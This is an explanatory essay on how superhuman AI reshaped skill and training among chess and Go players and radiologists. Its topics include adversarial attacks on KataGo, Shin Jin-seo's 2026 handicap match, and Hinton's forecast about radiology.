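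Neural-network engines brought no measurable improvement at the top. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and began to give up material more readily for long-term pressure. He went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, yet by the engine's standard he had played slightly better in 2012 and 2013. The accuracy of the top players and the juniors fell in 2020 and 2021. The drop did not show up as a lasting change in the statistical model, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster games or playing from home during the pandemic may have caused it. Anicker thinks it more likely that players deliberately chose inferior moves to confuse each other. He offers no test of this, but if he is right, the best players were becoming harder to beat while their accuracy scores got worse.

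A natural experiment involving much older machines gives better evidence about cause. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared the two regions, using over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. While only Western players had the machines, they gained about eleven Elo points relative to Soviet players, and the difference disappeared once both regions had them. Only players weaker than the best computer of the day benefited, and those with few tournaments nearby benefited most.

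Training with a computer also had a drawback. Gaessler and Piezunka studied games between Western and Soviet players in which someone blundered, defining a blunder as any move in the worst tenth by the engine's measure. A blunder normally makes the opponent more likely to win, but this effect was smaller when the opponent came from a region with chess computers. They argue that a machine never gets tired or distracted, so people who practise against one see fewer human mistakes and learn less about exploiting them.

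The finding is suggestive, but the study records only whether a player lived where chess computers were available, not whether the player owned one. Soviet chess training differed from Western training in other ways, some of which may have taught players to punish mistakes. The overall gain in rating shows that the machines did more good than harm.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

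Most players learn from an engine by entering a position and looking at the output. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's network that were new to people, and then to teach people those ideas.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had rejected. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activations along the two lines, they looked for the simplest vector *v* (the one whose entries have the smallest total size) that satisfies

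$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Such a vector represents something the good line has more of. Many were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in grandmasters' games explained them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did.

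Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores don't identify the players.

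| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. The grandmaster being tested developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead put the bishop two squares further forward, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justifies the apparent loss of time because it weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

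Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair, since it had four participants and no control group. The grandmasters may simply have started looking for stranger moves after seeing the first solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. A puzzle counted as solved only if the answer matched AlphaZero's, so a player could have scored well without understanding the idea, by developing a feel for the moves AlphaZero chooses. The grandmasters' comments suggest some understanding, since one explained in ordinary chess terms what a quiet queen move prevented and prepared.

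The experiment does not show how much of an engine's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected ideas that were teachable. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts in the early layers of a different chess network, also of grandmaster strength, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength.

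### Engine agreement as evidence of cheating

In 1997 Kasparov suspected that a person was helping Deep Blue, because one of its moves looked too human. Today the usual suspicion is that a player is getting help from an engine. The rules ban engines during play, but an ordinary phone can run one that beats any grandmaster, and a cheat may leave no physical trace. Officials and chess websites therefore also check whether a player's moves look too much like an engine's.

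The basic idea is to ask how often an honest player of a certain strength would choose the engine's move, and whether the suspect did so much more often. If the expected rate is *p*, and the suspect matched the engine on *m* of *n* moves, a simple measure of the surplus is

$$Z = \frac{m - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

In an invented example, an honest player would match the engine on 55% of moves, and the suspect has matched it on 175 of 270. The expected number is 148.5, and *Z* is about 3.2. An honest player would score that high by chance roughly once in 1,700 attempts, so screening 10,000 honest players would produce about six such results. The score is much stronger evidence if there was already another reason to suspect the player. A serious test also has to account for the difficulty of each position, because everyone finds a forced recapture.

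How often an honest player's moves should match an engine's is hard to estimate, because honest players learn from engines too. A player who has memorised an opening can match the engine for eighteen moves without cheating. If the best juniors suddenly begin to play more accurately, as they did in about 1999, a test based on the previous generation will make some of them look guilty, so the expected rate has to be updated as training changes.

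Engines help people judge a player's honesty as well as skill, and the two judgements can conflict. A high accuracy score indicates strong play, but beyond some point it also raises suspicion of cheating. A convincing explanation of how they found a move may help accused players, but other people will use an engine to check whether it makes sense.

These tests work best against players who copy many engine moves. A strong grandmaster might need help only once in a game, perhaps just a signal that the position contains something worth finding. One extra move that matches the engine's choice, out of thirty or forty, hardly changes *Z*, so organisers have to rely on searching players and delaying the broadcast of moves to counter that kind of cheating.

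## Go after AlphaGo: retirement, imitation and a changed idea of skill

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and a stone's value may depend on fights that begin a hundred moves later. Nobody had found a formula that scored such positions reliably, so Deep Blue's method did not work in Go.

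Professionals relied on trained intuition and were proud of it. The traditional Korean title for nine dan, the highest rank, means "the one who entered the realm of gods", according to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*. According to New America's *Be Like Lee* (2016), many people considered Go a more human game than chess, and for a long time programs were too weak to challenge that view. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) puts the Elo ratings of programs before AlphaGo below 2,000 and those of the best human players at around 3,800. By the Elo formula, a top professional would lose about one game in 30,000 to such a program.

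Lee Sedol had won more international titles than all but one other player, and he and other experts expected him to beat AlphaGo 5–0. The program had beaten Fan Hui, a European professional, but Fan ranked well below Lee. The experts were confident because they knew a lot about older programs and very little about AlphaGo, not because they were in denial. AlphaGo had also become much stronger in the five months since it played Fan.

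### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo combined a search of possible continuations with neural networks. DeepMind trained the networks on 30 million moves from human games and then refined them through millions of games AlphaGo played against itself.

The match took place in March 2016, and AlphaGo won the first three games. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

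Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google also rated a 1 in 10,000 choice for a human player. Fans still celebrate it as a triumph of human imagination, but Lee was less proud of it. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he would not have played the move against a person and chose it to make the program miscalculate. He felt he had cheated, so he played the fifth game without trying to trick the program and lost.

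### Ke Jie's defeat and Lee's retirement

Around New Year 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo played leading professionals online under the name "Master". It won all 60 games, including some against Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player. It often invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge, much earlier in the game than professionals thought wise. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that players at first thought the program had lost its mind, but couldn't stop praising its methods after it won every game.

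Ke played the 3-3 move himself in May 2017, on the seventh move of his first official game against AlphaGo. He lost that game and the next two. Ke, who was 19 and had already won four world titles, broke down in tears after the third game, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. DeepMind retired AlphaGo the same year.

After his defeat by AlphaGo, Lee at first wanted to study more. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as saying in 2016 that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (*Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*).

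His later explanations were less about rank. *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns* (2024) quotes a 2024 New York Times interview in which he said he could no longer enjoy the game. In 2026 he told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art and had inspired fans by developing new techniques. "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said.

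These reasons are compatible, but he gave the fullest ones years after the event, when he was also lecturing about AI. His case isn't typical, since most professionals carried on. Still, he describes losing both first place and his view of himself as someone who added to human knowledge of Go, because a program could now do that better.

### Training with KataGo

After DeepMind retired AlphaGo, outside programmers built open-source programs on the same principles. Korean professionals now mostly use KataGo, which marks the move it rates highest with a blue spot and shows the winning probability of each alternative. It also predicts the score and who will own each point on the board.

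*A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reposts Michelle Kim's report on her visits to players who train this way. Before a match, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, spends most of his waking hours with KataGo, following the blue spots and trying to work out the reasons for them. His nickname is "Shintelligence". A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go) found that his moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players.

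Those percentages make sense only in comparison with each other. Minkyu Shin (a researcher, not the player) and colleagues found that about 40% of professional moves in their own data matched the program's choice, even though much of the data predated AlphaGo. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where agreement may be easier, and any such rate also depends on which program researchers use.

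Many professionals say that the first 50 moves of a game are now often identical to AI's suggestions. Ke complained in 2021 that endless repetition of the same openings was painful to watch. Players also follow suggestions they can't explain. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, found that the intuition she had built over years was wrong and she had to start again. She describes learning from KataGo as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that even top players had not yet worked out the general principles behind the program's moves.

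The same software has given more people access to strong training. Professionals used to learn by studying with top players, in male circles that women found hard to enter. Now anyone can study with a program stronger than any of those players. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs in 2024 as the only woman in them. She says checking the top men's games with AI showed her how many mistakes they made and "broke the psychological barrier".

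It is plausible that AI caused women's progress, since Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess computers helped players who had limited opportunities to train with other people. But two successful players do not prove it, and Choi Jeong was already the best woman in the world.

### Better openings, but only after 2017

To measure how professionals' play changed, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared each human move with the one a program would have played in the same position. If *V* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after a move, the gap is

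$$\Delta = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{human's move})$$

They calculated it for 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average move lowered the player's winning probability by 3.5 percentage points. They checked the measure on a 13-year-old professional who had admitted using AI in an online match. Her average gap in the first 50 moves was 1.0 percentage point in that game and 2.4 in her others.

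The gap hardly changed in the year and a half after Lee's defeat. It narrowed clearly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, became available. Players improved in the first 50 moves of each game, but not in moves 51 to 140, where they make their most serious mistakes.

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves but improved once they could see a program's "reasoning". Leela Zero did not explain its moves, so "reasoning" is an overstatement. But players could try their own move, see the program's reply and watch the winning probability fall, which they could not do with a record of AlphaGo's games. They could also do this for as many positions as they liked, so the amount of practice may have mattered as much as the kind of information.

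Other comparisons help narrow down the cause. Professionals who were doing military service, and so couldn't train with the programs, did not improve, though they probably also had less time for other practice. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so extra games against a computer were not enough. Professionals seem to have needed a program that was stronger than they were and that they could consult. The exact timing is less certain, because Choi and colleagues found that the improvement began right after February 2017, when an earlier program, Leela, adopted AlphaGo's methods.

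Their study covers the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's update, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Serious errors, which they define as drops of at least ten points, fell by about a third.

Players of every level improved, but weaker professionals improved slightly more, by up to 49% compared with 45% for the top tenth. Players under 27 gained 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older players. The 0.20 figure is an average over the first 30 moves. Over the first 180 moves it falls to 0.05, which implies that after move 30 younger players gained only about 0.02 points more per move than older ones.

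All these measurements use a program to judge play, so they partly measure how closely players imitate programs. Results of games between people are a more independent test. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% in the next three years. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as talented teenagers matured. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate the gain at 2.4 percentage points, and they attribute only about a fifth of it to better opening moves. No group of professionals is known to have avoided AI entirely, so comparing age groups can only approximate its effect.

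A competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin and colleagues' data show only a minimal effect on human performance. For the game as a whole, that fits the evidence better than the enthusiastic accounts do. If both players open more accurately, neither gains an advantage, and they still have to play the difficult middle of the game. But a 30% smaller gap in the part of the game that professionals had studied most is a large change, especially since opening quality had barely improved in the previous 66 years.

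### More new moves and fewer openings

That long comparison comes from the 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They also measured each game's novelty by how early it reached a sequence of moves nobody had played before. After AlphaGo, new sequences began to appear earlier, even though the growing record of past games should have made them appear later.

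The gap in quality between new and familiar moves also narrowed. Before AI, a novel move was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was still worse, but by only 0.09 points, so players lost little by departing from tradition.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite. The study covers joseki, the standard exchanges that players use to settle a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight. For 15 years, the four most popular patterns together made up 8–13% of the total. After Leela's release, the top four's share rose to 37%, and one pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7%.

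Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market by adding up the squares of their shares. Choi and colleagues did the same for the patterns:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here *sᵢ* is the share of pattern *i*. If *n* patterns were equally popular, *H* would be 1/*n*. *H* rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if professionals had gone from choosing among 200 equally common patterns to choosing among 20.

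The two findings are compatible because novelty compares a game with earlier games, while concentration compares players with their contemporaries. If everyone abandons the old patterns for the same new ones, play becomes both more novel and more uniform. Players can also combine a few standard corner patterns in many ways, so the whole board may be new even if each corner pattern is familiar.

### Principles or memorised answers

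Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain the improvement. After they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99% of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the historical record hardly changed the rise in novelty.

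These tests make it unlikely that professionals recite whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation on a smaller scale. A player can use a memorised corner sequence on a board that is new as a whole, or remember the program's second choice, which the first test would count as a departure from the program. The increased use of a few joseki suggests that such memorisation is common.

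The top tenth of professionals converged more than the bottom tenth. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the top group's choices and 52.6% of the bottom group's. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players understand better why the new patterns work. But stronger players may also study longer and copy more carefully, which would produce the same data.

A reader commenting on an essay by Karlsson points out a third possibility between understanding principles and memorising answers, which is that seeing many refuted alternatives may mainly train players to recognise patterns. That is close to Kim Chae-young's gut feeling, and it would explain how players improve in unfamiliar positions without being able to state a rule. A human teacher could at least try to explain a move, whereas a player who doubts KataGo's suggestion can only explore further with KataGo, so the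 check depends on the same program's evaluations.

Evidence from later in the game is more mixed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. They repeatedly placed an extra stone at random and recorded how the program KataGo changed its predictions of who would own each point. If distant areas often change together, a player can't settle one without affecting the others. Over the first 200 moves, professionals since 2016 have kept their positions more interconnected than their predecessors did, and closer in this respect to positions in games between programs.

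This suggests that professionals have learned something about whole-board play that they could not have learned by memorising corner sequences. However, the rise began in about 2008, when programs were still weak, so AI cannot be the whole cause. A more interconnected board isn't necessarily a sign of better play, since beginners' boards are the most interconnected of all. Professionals' errors still increase through the middle of the game as unsettled fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low.

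### What Go players now count as skill

Players once showed their personality in their openings. Lee was known for provocative moves that invited chaos, and Ke for agile, imaginative ones. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less of their thinking time on standard patterns and more on later positions that they can't prepare in advance. Calculation and judgement in the middle of the game now matter more to the result, and Lee says that Go has become a "mind sport".

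As in chess, players were doing more than saving face, because fighting well in the middle game had always won games. Fans also still prefer human games. The commentator Park Jeong-sang finds games between programs too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. Shin Jin-seo says he can tell a story through Go that only a human can tell, but he also calls AI a reason to keep improving and says he can't be arrogant with it around. He developed as a player while programs were surpassing humans, and he values the human contest without claiming to be the authority on the best move.

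Lee has become more hopeful too. He told Michelle Kim that AI might help people play a masterpiece, a game without mistakes between two equal opponents. According to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, a Korean newspaper report, he said in September 2026 that the difference in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo was like that between heaven and earth, and that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they study AI. He can believe this and still regret what happened to the game, because today's players may be stronger than he was but have less to discover for themselves.

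## Two tests of trust in Go programs: the 2022 exploit and the 2026 handicap match

Professionals who follow KataGo's suggestions without understanding them rely on its record. That record is excellent, but they can't infer from it how the program will do in rare positions, or how well a strong player who has studied it could do with a head start. Two events have tested the program in these situations. In 2022 researchers found a way to beat KataGo almost every time, and in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo won a handicap match against it that most people in the Go world had expected him to lose.

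### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and deeper searches whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

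A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The researchers added the rule and repeated the training.

The second attacker found a deeper flaw. It builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it until the whole ring can be captured, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

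The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo already plays better than any human when it searches about 128. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Yet the attacker is bad at Go, and most amateurs can beat it. Elo ratings cannot represent this result. The formula would place the attacker about 620 points above KataGo for scoring 97.3% against it, and the amateurs who beat the attacker even higher. A rating describes how a player does against a range of ordinary opponents, so it can fail to reflect a weakness that none of them tries to exploit.

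### Kellin Pelrine's wins

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying records of the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that someone outside the research team ran on KGS, an online Go server. It was the strongest program available there. He also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost never lose to any human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

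Pelrine could not have beaten KataGo by playing ordinary good moves. He won because he knew about a specific weakness in it. A computer had discovered that weakness, so his wins show that people can exploit such a flaw once they know about it, but not that they would have found it themselves.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022. He selected ring positions from the attacker's games, spent hours adding variations by hand, and had KataGo start about 0.08% of its training games from them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 test games against a version that searched before moving. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing rings.

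Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's, which had since continued with more positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. They trained new attackers against each of the three and let the defending program search 65,536 positions per move.

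| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to KataGo's training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The two kinds of extra training made KataGo harder to beat, since the original attacker had won 82% of its games against a much deeper search. But neither made KataGo safe. Training the last attacker from the nine rounds took only 26% as much computing power as training the version of KataGo it attacked.

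Another attacker, which didn't rely on rings, set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 512 positions per move, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. However, the defence doesn't carry over to variations of that attack. People see the different rings as much the same and find them about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo could learn to handle one ring and still lose to another with a slightly different shape inside it.

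The newest version of KataGo in these tests is from May 2024. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, said in an August 2026 interview with the blogger Frank Lantz that the obvious forms of the attack no longer work, but that he fully believes many other weaknesses exist. He knows the program well, but he cites no new attacker trained against the current version, and newly trained attackers defeated the earlier repairs.

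### Why professionals had not found it

KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses in the three years before their attack. They list rings among the known failures of Go programs, so somebody may have noticed an occasional misjudgement, but they say it was not known that a player could exploit the mistake consistently.

The best-supported explanation is that large rings are very uncommon in normal play. If *r* is the share of games that contain one, *w* is the program's win rate in ordinary games and *u* is its win rate in games with a ring, its overall win rate is

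$$P = (1-r)\,w + r\,u$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that *w* is 99.9% and *u* is only 5%. If a ring occurs in one game in 10,000, *P* is 99.89%, and nobody would notice the difference. An opponent who can produce a ring in 95% of games lowers *P* to about 10%, although the program has not changed. Professionals had no reason to play this way, because it means making moves that would lose to a competent human.

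A deeper analysis with KataGo would not necessarily have revealed the problem either. In ten positions where KataGo had lost to an earlier attacker, raising the search to 500,000 positions corrected the mistake in eight. But when the researchers took five positions from games the final attacker had won and let KataGo search a billion positions in each, it still chose a losing move every time.

It is not yet known why the network misjudges rings. Wu suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting that it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as safe. Changing a single stone to break a ring can transform KataGo's evaluation while hardly affecting the real situation on the board. This supports Wu's explanation by showing that the ring shape triggers the error, but it does not show that double counting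 causes it.

Wu also suggested that the convolutional design might be the cause, but the transformer lost in the same way. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent who exploits its blind spots. They have not tested this by training an equally strong program another way.

It is also unclear how much professionals overtrusted KataGo. Nobody has shown that bad advice about rings ever made any of them lose a game, and they had good reason to trust the program on openings, which were mostly what they used it for. Treating its record as a guarantee about every position would have been a mistake. Anyone who believed in 2022 that no human could beat KataGo was making that mistake, as Pelrine's wins showed.

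### The terms of Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap in each game, so he placed two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. In an even game, White receives points to compensate for moving second, and Morse estimates that about 7.5 is fair. KataGo, playing White, received half a point. Morse puts Shin's total advantage at 18 to 18.5 points, while 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts it at about 17.

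The time rules also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turn. Normally a program can use its opponent's time to work out replies in advance.

Even so, few people expected Shin to win the match. Yonhap reported that most people in the Go world thought a single win would count as a success. Games against FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave some evidence for this view. FineArt regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games, and Morse says it wins about 90% of them. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least one game out of three 27% of the time, but at least two only 2.8% of the time.

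Shin was more optimistic. According to 羊城晚报, he had set out to win all three games, and he began to think that even one win would be hard only after he lost the first.

### A loss and two wins

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to the Korean newspaper report *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). KataGo had made a very unusual move near a corner at the start. As Morse recalls Shin's explanation, Shin took it to mean that the program would play tricky moves to exploit him instead of the best ones. He became too cautious, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. Morse had also assumed from the move that KataGo was in a special mode for handicap games, but the organisers had not turned that mode on. Shin's misreading of the program may therefore have hurt him as much as the move itself.

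In the second game Shin made better use of his knowledge of the program. He chose the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated corner sequence that fills a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin had learned the right answers from KataGo and memorised them. KataGo cannot represent the possibility that its opponent knows a sequence by heart, so Morse thinks it treated the corner as a fight in which a human was likely to go wrong.

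The hardest part came after the corner, when KataGo started a fight in the middle of the game. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing, but he found the right reply and won by 4.5 points after almost five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it, but Pelrine had already done so while giving KataGo a head start instead of taking one.

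Shin won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He mostly avoided fighting, and used an attack at move 80 to build a large area at the top and in the centre. He gave up only 7 points of his initial lead of about 18.5, or roughly 0.06 points for each move he made. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of these points deliberately to keep the position simple. Morse says that professionals who beat FineArt at two stones usually win by half a point and seldom by more than three and a half.

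### How much the wins prove

Shin's two wins do not show that he could beat KataGo on equal terms. A loss of 7 points over a game is about equal to the compensation White normally gets for moving second, so one could infer that Shin would have a chance if he moved first and White got no compensation. Morse draws this inference but says he doesn't believe it.

One reason for doubt is that KataGo was not playing at full strength, because its handicap mode was off. That mode uses a network trained in games between copies of KataGo with unequal amounts of search, so that it learns aggressive moves that a weaker opponent can't answer. Without the mode, KataGo plays as if against its equal, which is a poor way to recover from 18 points behind. Morse thinks the handicap mode would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin and might have won it for KataGo.

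Three games are also too few to measure Shin's chances. If his real chance was 10% per game, he was very lucky, but winning at least two of the three would be unremarkable if it was about 40% or higher. The forecasters had relied on games against another program, in which professionals had only a minute per move and little at stake. Their estimate may have been about right for those games but wrong for the best player in the world with five hours to think.

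Still, the pessimism went beyond the evidence in one respect. According to 羊城晚报, when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents tend to assume that it has already worked out an answer, which affects their nerves and their choice of moves. Morse describes the usual experience more bluntly: "if you fight against the AI you've already lost". This is a sensible rule of thumb, and Shin's first game fits it. But in the second game he fought KataGo and survived, which he could not have done if he had treated its attack as proof that he was losing.

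Morse thinks that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging the resulting positions. This is one teacher's impression, and nobody has measured it. If Morse is right, it would reverse the old expectation that machines are better at calculation and humans at judgment. It would also explain why simplifying the board worked so well, since a simpler position leaves less to judge. Morse adds that Shin, in commentaries on his own games, sometimes calls a KataGo recommendation an error and explains which move he believes is correct. To do that, a player has to trust the program in most positions but have grounds for overriding it in a few, a skill that also matters for people who oversee AI systems.

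The sponsors plan to hold the match every year against the top-ranked player and to make KataGo gradually stronger. According to Morse, the next match may keep the two stones but turn on the handicap mode and let the program think during its opponent's turn. If Shin plays again under those rules, the result will help show how much of his success came from the settings.

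## Radiologists since 2016: how the profession redefined its work

Go players learned that a machine had surpassed them when they lost to it, but radiologists first heard a forecast about software that mostly didn't exist yet. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. A radiology resident (a doctor in specialist training), writing in The New Republic in 2024, quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. Hinton allowed that it might take ten, and he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

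The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected, but doctors did. Hinton made the same claim at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well", according to a remark of his quoted in a forum thread on the radiology site AuntMinnie. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is nearly the whole job and hospitals are allowed to let a machine do it alone.

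Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. Two years later, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He conceded more in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he said his idea of a radiologist had come from a former student who didn't particularly like people and only interpreted scans. So he had talked about image analysis in 2016 partly because he thought it was the whole job. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists helping in a few tricky cases.

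### Numbers, pay and vacancies

The United States has about 10% more radiologists than ten years ago, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 vacancies, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025), an essay in Works in Progress, puts average income lower, at $520,000, but still 48% above the 2015 figure.

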